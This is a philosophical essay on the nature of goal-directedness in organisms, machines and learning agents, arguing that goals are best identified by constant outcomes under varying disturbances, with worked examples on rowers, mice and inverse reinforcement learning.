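People seem to be the hardest case for an external account, because their goals come from what they want. Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, compare two swimmers moving away from a beach. A current carries one out against her will, while the other swims out to escape noisy children. Field theory counts both movements as goal-directed, but only the second swimmer is directed by a want. The theory treats a want as a field too, a large pattern of brain activity that surrounds the smaller centres controlling movement. Babcock and McShea define agency as direction by fields inside the organism,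 so only the second swimmer acts as an agent.

McShea compares the influence of an emotion on thought to moving a balloon. If someone moves a balloon two inches to the left, the gas molecules inside move the same distance on average, while each keeps moving erratically. In his view, an emotion changes slowly and steers many quick thoughts in a similar way, without determining any one of them. This would explain why a man who intends to clear the pinecones from his yard can stop for a snack, answer a message and still go out to do it.

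This is the most speculative part of the theory, and McShea proposed it only tentatively. The likeness to a balloon doesn't show that a want physically surrounds the centres that control movement. But the idea offers a way to explain Taylor's example of the woman who searches her house for keys she left on a train. The keys can't guide her, but her want is in her brain and can keep bringing her back to the search. Field theory would still have to explain what makes that pattern of activity a want for keys rather than gloves.

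### Cooling tea and living bodies

In *Living systems are targeted* (*Biology and Philosophy*, 2025), Miguel García-Valdecasas objects that field theory counts too many physical processes as teleological. He distinguishes *terminal* processes, which run towards greater entropy (roughly, disorder), from *targeted* ones, which use that same tendency to stay away from equilibrium.

The distinction between terminal and targeted processes matters because a cup of tea appears to meet all the conditions of field theory, even though its process is only terminal. Hot tea cools to room temperature, iced tea warms to it, and reheated tea cools again, while the surrounding room acts on the tea consistently. A human body also loses heat to the room, but it uses energy from food to stay at 37°C, which is a targeted process. García-Valdecasas adds that living systems generate their own sources of guidance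 and are targeted with respect to themselves as well as to outside fields. He thinks field theory can't account for this because it models every goal-directed system on an artifact.

Field theorists already accept that simple systems can be goal-directed. Babcock and McShea count even a rock falling down a well as goal-directed, though only minimally, because gravity directs it to the bottom. They would presumably say the same of the tea. In their view, the rock lacks self-direction because it controls no part of itself, whereas a bacterium controls its flagellum, the whip-like tail that propels it. They drew this distinction partly to answer earlier critics, including García-Valdecasas and Terrence Deacon.

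Field theorists could also reply that their theory already includes guidance that living things produce for themselves. For example, an embryo's cells secrete the substances whose gradients direct them. Field theorists could therefore accept that terminal and targeted processes differ, and treat them as two kinds of goal-directed system, without changing the definition of goal-directedness.

That reply explains guidance better than it explains staying away from equilibrium. Babcock and McShea explain self-direction by the number and depth of the fields nested inside a system, but a system can have many nested fields without maintaining itself. A torpedo has a control unit that directs its motor and rudder. However many layers of control an engineer added inside it, the torpedo would not replace its own fuel or repair its own casing, unlike a bacterium, which feeds itself and rebuilds its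 own parts.

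## Views that locate the goal in representation, history, self-maintenance or the observer

Philosophers and biologists have proposed several candidates for the defining feature of a goal, including self-repair, an inner state that represents the goal, a history of selection, and a benefit to some living thing. A few writers suspect that goals depend on the observer. Most people who hold these views accept that goal-directed systems tend to be plastic and persistent, but deny that a constant outcome is what makes something a goal.

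### An inner state that stands for the goal

Human behaviour is the best argument for defining goals by internal representations. Okasha points out that people often pursue a goal briefly and then do something else, and that when one method fails they may try another, change their goal or give up. Someone who abandons Italian after one difficult lesson shows little plasticity or persistence, but she still went to the lesson to learn Italian. Okasha thinks theorists class such behaviour as goal-directed because it comes from a mental representation of the goal, not because it has much in common with the regulation of body temperature. A representation can also stand for something absent, as in Taylor's example of a woman who searches her house for keys that are on a train.

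Woodfield extended this account by analogy to any process that comes from an inner state sufficiently like wanting. In 1979 the philosopher Frederick Adams proposed a more mechanical account, in which a goal-directed system represents its goal, receives information about its present state, and uses that information to reduce the difference between the two. Okasha's version is more general. He suggests that all goal-directed processes may involve an inner state that represents the endpoint and helps to bring it about. Representations need not be conscious, and cognitive scientists attribute them to parts of the brain as well as to whole people.

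Some animals do seem to contain a standard of this kind. *Mistakes in action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) describes young male zebra finches, which learn to sing by imitating their fathers and practise thousands of times. Recordings show that neurons that release dopamine, a chemical involved in reward, are more active when an attempt comes closer to the father's song. The bird gets no food for improving, so it is presumably comparing its song with one it remembers.

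Another test, by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson, uses a rat that has learned to press a lever for food. Conditioning then makes the food unattractive. According to Okasha, Dickinson regards a rat that keeps pressing as acting from habit, whereas a rat that was pressing for the sake of the food should stop. The two rats would have behaved alike before the conditioning. An invariance theorist can accept this result, because the rats still behave differently when conditions change. The test shows that "getting food it likes" describes the second rat's goal better than "getting this food", which is too narrow.

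Representations are harder to find in simple systems. The arms of a Watt governor rise as the engine speeds up, so perhaps they represent its speed, but it is hard to find a part that represents the target speed. A tadpole's genes would have to represent a frog, and Okasha admits that this is more controversial than saying that a brain represents things. Even behaviour that looks planned may not involve a plan. *Portia*, a hunting spider, seems to scan the terrain before making a detour that takes its prey out of sight, but experiments Okasha cites show that it follows a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of vision, which sets its direction at each moment.

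Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, cite a study of mice whose brains encoded how far they had progressed through a task, and conclude that the mice need not represent the goal to reach it. A supporter of the representational view could reply that encoding progress involves representing what the progress is towards.

Hill and colleagues object to putting any such mechanism into the definition. A bird might build its nest by a fixed series of movements, by responding to the state of the nest so far, or by memory and learning. Biologists are still investigating which, and requiring one of these mechanisms by definition would prejudge the answer. An invariance account avoids this problem because under it *Portia*'s detours can count as directed at the prey whatever produces them. But, as Okasha replied to Nagel, people may recognise goal-directed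 processes by their behaviour even if something inside makes them goal-directed.

It is also unclear what makes an inner state represent one outcome and not another. One answer is *teleosemantics*, which explains meaning by biological norms. Barandiaran and Rama note that most such work traces these norms to natural selection, so what a state represents depends on its history.

### A program or a history of selection

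Mayr had already included history in his definition, because he thought that evolution produced the programs that control goal-directed processes. Okasha considers the genetic program a metaphor at best, and reports that developmental geneticists now see the genome as reacting to its surroundings rather than as a fixed store of instructions. In many turtles, for example, the temperature of the nest determines whether an embryo becomes male or female. Mayr could treat the temperature as information that an open program uses, but he also held that the program starts the process, which is hard to reconcile with genes that act only after an outside signal.

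The philosopher Larry Wright offered a way to keep the history without the program. In *Teleological Explanations* (1976) he proposed that a system does *B* for the sake of *G* if and only if

- *B* tends to bring about *G*, and
- *B* occurs because it tends to bring about *G*.

A marble's rolling tends to bring it to the bottom of a bowl, which satisfies the first condition. It fails the second because the marble rolls due to its weight and the slope, and would roll just the same if a hole in the bottom let it fall through. A trained rat's lever pressing satisfies both conditions. The rat presses because pressing tends to produce food, and it eventually stops if the food stops coming. Natural selection can also make a behaviour satisfy the second condition. Salmon swim upstream because earlier salmon that did so tended to reach places where they could spawn. None of this involves backward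 causation, since the tendency exists before the behaviour it explains.

A history of selection also provides a standard that an individual can fall short of. Cuciniello (2026), in *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?*, gives the example of a goat born with two legs. Even if the goat can live, it counts as defective on this view, because four legs is the norm for goats. Similarly, a salmon that dies at sea was still on its way to the stream, because that is where the behaviour took its ancestors.

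Wright's formula is closer to an invariance account than it looks. If a rat presses the lever because pressing tends to produce food, it would presumably have done something else had something else produced food, which is a counterfactual form of plasticity. But unlike an invariance account, Wright's "because" refers to how the behaviour came about, so two systems that would do the same things in all conditions could still have different goals.

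In Donald Davidson's "swampman" story (1987), lightning happens to produce an exact copy of a man. Suppose it instead copied a rat that had learned its way around a maze. The copy would go right when the left passage was blocked, as the original does, but neither learning nor selection would have shaped it. On a strictly historical view, the copy isn't yet trying to reach the food. An invariance theorist can say that it is, and anyone who wanted to predict its route would have to treat the two rats alike. Selection still explains why rats evolved to look for food, but that concerns the behaviour's function, which can differ from its goal, as it does for the plankton that keep the light around them constant.

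Cuciniello has a different worry, that appeals to selection eliminate goals instead of explaining them. A biologist who asks what a trait is for gets a mechanistic answer about which ancestors left offspring. In that answer, the living organism contributes nothing to its own goals.

### The organism's own continued existence

Supporters of the *organisational approach* look for the source of goals in how an organism keeps itself going now. They distinguish processes, in which matter and energy change, from *constraints*, which shape a process but stay the same over the period considered. An amoeba's outer membrane, for instance, controls what passes between the cell and its surroundings. Over a longer period the membrane is also a process, because the amoeba continually rebuilds it.

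A set of constraints has *closure* when each depends on another in the set and at least one other depends on it. For example, the heart depends on the lungs for oxygen, and the lungs depend on the heart for blood. On this approach, the organism's goal is to maintain this organisation, and each part's function is what it contributes to that goal.

This explains why some outcomes matter to a system and others don't. *A Matter of Time* points out that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour, so returning to a preferred state is not enough to tell them apart. A thermostat is unharmed if the room stays cold, but a cell that can't repair its membrane soon dies. Someone chose the thermostat's temperature, whereas the cell's requirements follow from what it needs to continue existing.

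Barandiaran and Rama add that a theory of goals must allow for error. If a goal is simply an attractor, a system can never fail, because whatever state it ends in counts as its goal. Every organism's main goal would be to die. This is a good objection to defining goals by attractors alone, but persistence answers it. Organisms die wherever they start, but their responses to disturbances mostly postpone death.

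Barandiaran and Rama's own account still requires compensation for perturbations, but adds conditions on how a behaviour starts and ends. A walker who finds a 50-euro note wasn't walking to find it, because the walk didn't begin in relation to the note. Bending down to pick it up, however, is goal-directed. An agent should go on to something else when it succeeds, and when it fails it should adjust what it is doing, find another way, or give up in favour of a goal that fits with its others. A faulty washing machine that repeats its cycle endlessly does none of these things.

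They test the account on a mistake infants make at eight to twelve months. An experimenter hides a toy at place A at least three times, and the infant finds it each time. The experimenter then hides it at place B in full view, but after a few seconds the infant goes to A. In one experiment, infants who had been going left to reach A moved to the other side of the table, which put B on their left. They went left again and found the toy. Someone who looked only for what stayed the same might conclude that the infants' goal was to go left.

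Other evidence suggests that the infant's goal is the toy. If an experimenter moves the box while an infant is crawling towards it, the infant changes course. Infants also look more at the people around them just after a mistaken search, which suggests that they expected to find something. Barandiaran and Rama explain the mistake as a conflict between the habit of going to A and the memory of seeing the toy hidden at B. Changing course to follow the box is ordinary persistence, which any invariance theorist would look for, but a record of outcomes would leave out the infant's surprise at an empty box.

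The organisational approach also relies on constancy. In its simplest version, which Cuciniello calls the minimal model, an organism replaces its materials and adjusts its activities while the relations between its constraints stay the same. If it loses a kidney, for example, the other one grows to compensate. Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio, who developed this version, call this constancy the "invariance of closure". An invariance theorist can therefore accept the minimal model as a special case. Sommerhoff's definition left open how to choose the focal condition, and the minimal model offers a way to do so, but only for systems that maintain themselves.

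Cuciniello thinks the minimal model makes goals compatible with ordinary causation, but only by reducing purpose to physiology. The model also has trouble explaining tadpoles, which dismantle their own gills and tails instead of preserving their current organisation. Leonardo Bich and Derek Skillings reply that becoming a frog is not the tadpole's goal. They see development as a regulated series of organisations, each of which maintains itself. They accept the surprising consequence that development doesn't start with the fertilised egg, because the egg's first divisions produce cells that don't yet form one integrated organism.

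This still doesn't explain why the regulation produces a frog. Some supporters answer that the regulatory systems evolved, but then, as Cuciniello observes, the goals come from natural selection. An invariance account can handle development more easily, because a tadpole reaches the form of a frog despite many disturbances, and on that account this is enough to make the form a goal.

Some behaviour destroys the system that produces it, as when a torpedo hits its target and explodes. Barandiaran and Rama allow that an artefact may be goal-directed towards an end that someone else has given it, but deny that it has a purpose of its own. This is harder to say of an animal. Okasha describes ants infected with a liver fluke, a parasitic worm. Every evening an infected ant climbs a blade of grass and clamps its jaws to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. The fluke needs this to happen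 to complete its life cycle. If the ant would also get to the tip after someone knocked it down or blocked its way, an invariance theorist would count reaching the tip as a goal, even though doing so does nothing to maintain the ant.

### Benefits and mistakes

The ant's climb does at least benefit the fluke. Bedau argues that benefiting something is at least part of what distinguishes goal-directed systems from those that merely return to equilibrium. A woodpecker benefits from searching for grubs, while a pendulum can come to rest without benefiting anyone.

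He supports this with two examples in which a marble in a bowl has a beneficiary. In the first, a creature has an organ built like a marble in a bowl and keeps its balance as long as the marble stays at the bottom. In the second, someone puts a bowl and marble on a surface to find out how steady it is. In both, the marble moves exactly as it would without a beneficiary, but it has a function and belongs to a goal-directed system.

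Bedau uses "good for" to mean more than "needed by". The whirlpool in a draining bath needs a supply of water, but the water isn't good for it, because a whirlpool has no interests. He thinks a plant does have interests, since it can be better or worse off regardless of what anyone else cares about.

An invariance theorist can reply that Bedau has added more than a benefit to the marble. The marble gets a beneficiary only by becoming part of a creature or a person's tool, and creatures and people are already plastic and persistent. Bedau partly anticipated this reply by noting that a simple equilibrium system could belong to a complex solar system without either having a goal. But his example shows only that complexity isn't enough. A fairer test would be a system that reaches the same outcome by varied means and benefits nobody. A torpedo that homes on hospital ships because it is badly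 tuned comes close. Bedau could say that it only behaves as if it had a goal, but the people on the ships would still have to treat it as having one.

Hill and colleagues emphasise mistakes instead of benefits. They argue that goal-directed activities are alike in that they can go right or wrong. Blood should clot quickly where a vessel is cut, and not elsewhere. The platelets that start a clot detect the injury only indirectly, by responding to a short sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that injury exposes. Hill and colleagues call such a sign a *marker*. Animals also use markers to stop an activity. Mammals stop eating partly because their stomachs have stretched, which happens hours before all the nutrients reach the tissues that need them.

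Relying on a marker makes mistakes possible. If the same amino acids appear on a fatty deposit in an artery, a clot can form without an injury and block the artery. Clots seem to form where the amino acids appear at least as reliably as they stop bleeding, so an invariance account has to explain why the goal isn't to form a clot wherever the amino acids appear.

Mohan Matthen and Edwin Levy raised a similar objection to Nagel in 1984. In autoimmune disease, the immune system attacks the body's own cells with the same mechanisms it uses against microbes, so Nagel would apparently have to say that its goal is to destroy the body. Hill and colleagues answer that the goal is still to destroy infectious agents. They consider the attack a mistake, because the body's cells carry markers that the immune system can't distinguish from those of an infection.

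An invariance theorist could treat the fatty deposit as a disturbance that the clotting system can't handle, like an empty fuel tank in a torpedo. But this works only if the theorist has already decided that the relevant outcome is to stop bleeding. Hill and colleagues face the same problem, because they assume that organisms have survival goals and judge a response correct if it serves those goals. They explain how a system can pursue a goal through signs and therefore make mistakes, but they say less about what makes an outcome a goal.

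Markers do count against the idea that a field alone directs an organism. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* uses smell to find the bacteria it eats, and some harmful bacteria smell like food. Worms that approach these bacteria at first can learn from experience to avoid the smell. The bacteria have not changed, so the difference must be in the worms.

### The observer's part

All these views assume that goal-directed processes share something that a theory could identify. Okasha gives three reasons to doubt that these processes form a *natural kind*, a class whose members have something important in common apart from our interest in them.

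- Biologists in general seldom use the term "goal-directed", though neuroscientists and psychologists do. By contrast, "function" is common throughout biology.
- The examples are very varied. A tadpole becomes a frog, a salamander regrows a limb and a salmon finds its stream by quite different means, and understanding one of these processes tells us nothing about how the others work.
- Psychological studies suggest that people have a bias, from an early age, towards seeing purpose where there is none. Scientists and philosophers may share it.

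Okasha suggests that goal-directed processes may belong together only because of how people react to them. A firefly's mating display and a tadpole's metamorphosis both look like what we would see if something were aiming at a goal or had designed the process. This differs from Woodfield's analogy with wanting, because it doesn't require anything in the tadpole to resemble a desire. Okasha thinks we should accept this view if goal-directed processes turn out to have no inner mechanism in common, such as a representation of the endpoint.

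The variety of mechanisms is less of a problem than it seems. A system that corrects its errors too strongly will swing more and more widely, whether it is a machine chasing a light or a hand carrying a glass of water, so someone who understands this in the machine knows what to look for in the hand. Studying a torpedo won't show which cells a salamander uses to regrow a leg, though, and Okasha himself grants that the vocabulary of biologists proves little. The bias is a reason to check individual judgements, as researchers did in the experiments on *Portia*, but it doesn't show that all of them are wrong.

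Bedau considered a related proposal that a plastic and persistent system has a goal only if people take an interest in the state it maintains. He objected that there would then be no goals without people, and that organisms nobody ever discovers would have none. Besides, caring whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl doesn't give the marble a goal. These objections are strong against that proposal but weaker against Okasha's suggestion. A defender of Okasha could say that an undiscovered organism has goals in the sense that people *would* react to it in the usual way if they saw it.

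Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure the goal-directedness of artificial agents objectively. They examine a definition by MacDermott and colleagues (2024), under which an agent is directed at an outcome to the extent that we can predict its choices by assuming it pursues that outcome as well as possible. A mouse that always takes the best route to the cheese scores highest, and one that wanders at random scores lowest.

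But the result depends on how the investigator describes the situation. A mouse's goal might be described as this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. If two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures how well a model fits an agent, not a property the agent has by itself.

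Rajcic and Søgaard also tested whether a neural network's goal can be identified from its weights, the numbers that determine its output. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained another program to tell from the weights which task each had learned. The program did no better than chance. They infer that systems can realise the same goal in so many ways that it leaves no distinctive trace inside. They acknowledge that the type of program they used may be partly responsible. Classification is also a weak example of having a goal.

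If the result extends to richer cases, it is a bigger problem for theories of representation than for invariance accounts. An investigator could probably tell the two groups of networks apart without examining any weights, by giving each network examples from both tasks and checking which ones it classified correctly. The investigator still chooses which descriptions of a goal to test, but does not decide the results. If a mouse runs to a yellow sponge as readily as to cheese, "something yellow" predicts its behaviour better than "cheese" does, whichever the investigator had in mind.

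## Why the constancy must be sought in outcomes rather than actions

An experimenter who wants to identify a mouse's goal can record its movements or the places they take it. Invariance accounts identify the goal by constancy in the places, because different movements can produce the same outcome.

An outcome depends partly on circumstances that the system doesn't set. Changes in these circumstances might make a torpedo miss its ship if it steered as before. If it still hits, its steering must have changed by the right amount to offset them. Over a range of such perturbations, the outcome can stay the same only if the action varies.

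Constant action in changing circumstances is therefore poor evidence of a goal. When a doctor taps the tendon below the knee, the leg kicks the same way whether a football or a vase is in front of it. Such action suggests a reflex, a habit, or a system to which the outcome makes no difference.

### Three rowers

Suppose that a current pushes a boat *d* metres sideways, the rower moves it *a* metres sideways, and it ends up *o* metres from a line across the river. Negative numbers mean left. Then

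*o* = *a* + *d*

Let *d* be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, each equally often. Its variance, the average squared distance from its mean, is (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4)/5 = 2. The variance of the outcome is

Var(*o*) = Var(*a*) + Var(*d*) + 2 Cov(*a*, *d*)

The last term, the covariance, measures how much the action and the disturbance vary together. If they were unrelated, it would be zero and the two variances would add up.

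| Rower's rule | Variance of the action | Outcome variance if action and disturbance were unrelated | Actual outcome variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = −*d* | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| *a* = 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| *a* = −0.9*d* | 1.62 | 3.62 | 0.02 |

The first rower's actions vary as much as the current does, and the boat always ends up on the line. The second rower does nothing, so the boat goes wherever the current takes it. The third leaves a tenth of each push uncorrected, and the boat ends up as much as 20 centimetres off. The third rower is still aiming for the line, so a goal should not require perfect constancy. A more sensible test is how far the variance in the boat's final position falls below what it would be if the rower's actions were unrelated to the current. For the third rower, it falls from 3.62 to 0.02.

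A rower's moves keep the outcome constant only if they offset the pushes, as in Sommerhoff's directive correlation. A rower who chose among the same five moves at random would produce an outcome variance of 4, twice that of the rower who does nothing. One who always rowed with the current (*a* = *d*) would produce a variance of 8. The control theorist William Powers later based an experimental test on comparing expected with actual variance.

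The comparison also needs a current that varies. If *d* were always 0, all three rowers would sit still on the line, and nobody could tell which of them were trying to stay there.

The disturbance may also come from inside the system. Russell quotes the surgeon Alexis Carrel, who wrote of healing wounds that "the result alone is invariable". A wound closes partly because the tissue underneath contracts and partly because skin cells spread over the surface. If something prevents one of these processes, the other speeds up, and the wound heals in the normal time.

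### Responses that were really outcomes

Psychologists between the wars also argued over whether to describe behaviour by actions or by outcomes. Heider (1939), in *Environmental Determinants in Psychological Theories*, distinguished *proximal* descriptions of behaviour, which refer to events close to the body such as muscle contractions, from *distal* ones, which refer to distant things such as the food an animal reaches. Stimulus-response theorists meant to describe behaviour proximally, but Heider argued that they kept switching to distal descriptions without noticing, because they found regularities there.

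One of Heider's examples was B. F. Skinner's work on rats that press a lever. Skinner found that the rate of pressing changed in lawful ways, but he granted that the number of different acts that would move the lever was "indefinite and very large". So "pressing the lever" describes what happens to the lever, whichever muscles the rat uses. Clark Hull proposed that a rat treats several routes to food as interchangeable because they all share one "goal reaction". Heider asked what made two of these reactions the same, and the only answer he could find was that they happened at the same place in the rat's surroundings.

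Some psychologists replied that responses vary at random in every experiment, so the variation needs no special explanation. Heider answered that "distal order cannot be derived from proximal disorder". The arithmetic supports his claim, since random strokes leave the boat less steady than no strokes at all.

Even among distal descriptions, many can fit the same movement. Heider imagined a particle moving along a straight path. It might be approaching one point, leaving another, or heading for a line that crosses its path. To find out what the particle is "really" doing, he suggested moving it to a new position and seeing which way it goes from there.

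### Brunswik and Heider on interchangeable means

Egon Brunswik made distal results the subject matter of psychology. In a 1936 paper that Heider quotes, Brunswik wrote that a goal may be "reached equally well by very different kinds of movements". For him, the main question was which results an organism can achieve despite varying circumstances. He called the substitution of one means for another *vicarious functioning*.

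He thought perception works in the same way. Brunswik (1937), in *Psychology as a Science of Objective Relations*, points out that people are surprised that they can cover a person in a doorway with one finger. The finger and the person take up equal space on the retina, but nobody normally sees them as the same size. People judge size by combining the retinal image with cues to distance, and these cues can replace one another. Brunswik reports experiments by B. E. Holaday in which the difference between the two eyes' images was enough to keep perceived size fairly constant, but closing one eye made almost no difference when the usual other cues were available.

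Brunswik compared the whole pattern to a convex lens, which takes rays spreading from one point and brings them together at another. *Brunswik's original lens model* (Wolf, 2005) quotes him as saying that the two end points correlate relatively highly, although each link in between may correlate only weakly with either. Brunswik therefore measured achievement by a correlation over many cases and gave little weight to single hits or misses.

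The correlation between the positions of a hand and a cup is an imperfect measure of whether the hand is reaching for the cup. Suppose the cup is equally likely to be at −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, and the hand starts at 0 and always moves a tenth of the way towards it. Their positions are perfectly correlated, but the hand never reaches the cup unless the cup is at 0. The gap between them has a variance of 1.62, compared with 2 if the hand had not moved. The size of the remaining gap is a better measure.

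Heider admired Brunswik's approach but thought it incomplete, because no animal reaches food without contracting muscles, and a list of the results it can achieve doesn't determine what it will do on a particular occasion. He was right that a goal leaves some things unexplained. Knowing that the rower is heading for the line doesn't tell us which arm he will pull with, but that is not a reason to identify his goal with his arm movements.

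In *The psychology of interpersonal relations*, Heider (1958) made equifinality, the convergence of different actions on one result, the mark of personal causation. A rock rolling downhill misses someone who steps aside, but an angry person who wants to hit them changes course and follows. This convergence makes us think the angry person means to hit them.

### Copying a policy or learning a reward

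The choice between actions and outcomes arises in practice in reinforcement learning, where a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each situation, and a *reward function* gives each state a number for how good it is. A machine that learns from an expert can copy the expert's policy or try to infer the reward the expert is pursuing. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied the second method and suggested that it might also reveal what a natural system is optimising. They preferred it because the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*.

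A learner who copies a driver's habit of braking 30 metres before a stop line may slide over the line when the road is icy. A learner who has worked out that the driver wants to stop at the line can brake earlier. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, says that a learned reward may also carry over to a different kind of robot doing a similar job. A robot with different limbs might be unable to copy the original movements.

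But a policy doesn't determine a unique reward. Ng and Russell proved that if the expert always takes action *a*₁, a reward *R* explains this if and only if, for every other action *a*,

(*P*ₐ₁ − *P*ₐ)(*I* − γ*P*ₐ₁)⁻¹ *R* ≥ 0

The matrix *P*ₐ gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state under action *a*, *I* is the identity matrix, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The inverse matrix multiplied by *R* gives the long-run value of each state if the expert carries on as before. The condition requires *a*₁ to lead to states at least as valuable, on average, as those any other action leads to. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies it, because every policy is then optimal.

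Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well rewards and policies transfer. They built artificial worlds with 20 states and five actions. The reward was the same in every world, but the actions had different effects. They gave each method 100 expert demonstrations from one or more of ten training worlds, then tested it in 1,000 new worlds and measured its worst shortfall from the best possible score. Some of the results follow, multiplied by 100. Lower numbers are better.

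| What the learner acquired | Training worlds differ about equally | Training worlds differ unevenly |
|---|---|---|
| A policy copied from one world | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| A reward inferred from one world | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| One policy copied from several worlds | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| A reward inferred from all ten worlds in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| A reward inferred from the most informative worlds | 2.86 | 12.63 |

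A reward inferred from one world did worse than a copied policy in both cases. This qualifies Ng and Russell's claim but fits the argument about outcomes. When circumstances don't vary, many goals predict the same actions, and a learner that picks the wrong goal acts wrongly as soon as circumstances change. Earlier work cited by Villin and colleagues had shown that two sufficiently different worlds can be enough to remove the ambiguity. When every training world gave the same information about the reward, copying the policy did about as well as inferring the reward.

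### Systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects

The rower adjusts each action to the current but always follows the same rule, *a* = −*d*. Suppose someone crosses the steering ropes, so that each move takes the boat the opposite way and *o* = −*a* + *d*. The old rule now gives *o* = 2*d*, with a variance of 8, which is worse than doing nothing. To stay on the line, the rower has to change the rule to *a* = *d*.

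*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe doesn't count as an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

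Their main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but because of ice it ends up on the side it chose with a probability of only *p* = 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9, and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

The same calculation gives the chances when *p*, *q* or both change.

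| *p* | *q* | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance if it chooses left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

A mouse that adapts has a 70 per cent chance of cheese in all four conditions, though its choice changes. A mouse that always goes right averages 50 per cent. To adapt, the mouse must be able to detect that conditions have changed, which it could do over repeated trials.

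The method can also separate an end from a means. The mouse's choice depends on the ice, which could be because it cares which square it lands on or only because it wants the cheese. Kenton and colleagues would test this by changing the setup so that the mouse's square no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then ignores changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a way to get the cheese.

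On this definition, a thermostat by itself is not an agent, because it would still switch the heater on when the room is cold, even if someone had rewired the heater to cool it. Kenton and colleagues do count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, because the designers would have built the thermostat differently if the heater cooled the room. They treat most machine-learned policies the same way, since these stop changing once training ends.

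An invariance theorist can still say that the thermostat has a goal, because it compensates for draughts and cold nights. On that view, a reversed heater is a perturbation outside the range it can compensate for. Adapting the rule gives a system a much wider range and is better evidence of a goal than adjusting the action under a fixed rule, but it isn't clear that having a goal should require it. A rower who panics when the ropes are crossed was surely trying to stay on the line before that.

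### Constant ends and constant mechanisms

Statisticians also look for what stays the same, but they do so to identify causes. In 2016 Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen introduced *invariant causal prediction*, which compares data from several environments to find variables whose relation to the quantity of interest is the same in all of them. The reasoning is that a causal mechanism should keep working the same way when other things change. Kenton and colleagues give the example of altitude and air temperature. Some countries are more mountainous than others, but the physical law by which temperature depends on altitude is the same everywhere.

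This assumption fails for a system that adapts. The rower's rule is *a* = −*d* with normal ropes and *a* = *d* with crossed ones, but the boat ends up in the same place either way. A search for rules that never change would discard the rower's rule. Kenton and colleagues conclude that methods based on independent mechanisms don't apply to an agent's decision rule, because the rule depends on how the rest of the world works.

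A thermostat's fixed rule would pass the statisticians' test, so one system can have both a constant mechanism and a constant outcome. But when regulation is good, correlations can fail to reveal causes. The first rower's boat is always on the line, so its position has no correlation with the current or the rowing, although it depends on both.

### Actions described as outcomes

One objection is that the distinction between actions and outcomes is only verbal. The second rower never moves the oars, but we could describe this as a constant outcome by saying that the boat always ends up where the current alone would have taken it. If we can redescribe any constant action as a constant outcome in this way, looking for constancy in outcomes excludes nothing.

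The new description mentions the current, but it describes *o* − *d*, which is just *a* and doesn't depend on the current. If we change the current and hold the rowing fixed, a genuine outcome would change, but *o* − *d* stays the same, so there is nothing to compensate for.

Some actions can also be correctly described as outcomes. Turning a torpedo's rudder ten degrees to port is an action to someone watching the ship. But the rudder's angle also depends on the pressure of the water against it. If the steering motor pushes harder when the pressure rises, the angle is an outcome that the motor keeps constant by varying its force. Whether something counts as an action or an outcome therefore depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. The thesis must be relative to that boundary, but it is just as testable, because for each boundary we can check whether anything varies to keep the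 supposed outcome the same.

### Dances and promises

A goal that seems to be an action can also be an outcome. A dancer, for example, wants to perform certain steps and needs no further result. To keep those steps the same, dancers make different muscular efforts on a sloping stage than on a level one. The steps are an outcome of those efforts, even though they are also something the dancer does.

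Promises are a harder case. Suppose Anna has promised to visit her uncle on Sunday. If the trains aren't running, she takes a bus, so her means vary in the usual way. But if her brother visits instead, she hasn't kept her promise, even if the uncle is just as happy. The outcome that defines her goal therefore has to include who brings it about. Russell's beetle, by contrast, stopped struggling to right itself when someone gave it an object to cling to.

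A person who refuses to lie whatever the consequences varies her words to keep them matched to her beliefs. Asked whether a shop is open, she says yes if she believes it is and no if she believes it isn't. The match is the constant outcome, although she seems to be a clearer counterexample because she refuses to lie however much the results vary. Even keeping a vow of silence may take different actions, such as leaving the room when a conversation becomes too tempting.

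These cases qualify the thesis but don't refute it, because an outcome can include an action, the person who performs it, or a relation between words and facts. A vow of silence might be so easy to keep that nothing ever threatens it. Someone keeping that vow would look like someone who had nothing to say, and we could tell them apart only by what each would do if tempted to speak.

### When only the ranking is constant

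Systems that try to maximise something are a more serious problem for this definition. The mouse had a 70 per cent chance of cheese in all four conditions because the numbers were symmetrical. If the ice becomes less slippery and *p* rises to 0.9, its best chance is 82 per cent. If *p* falls to 0.5, its chance is 50 per cent whichever way it goes. The outcome the mouse can achieve has changed, even though it still wants cheese as much as before.

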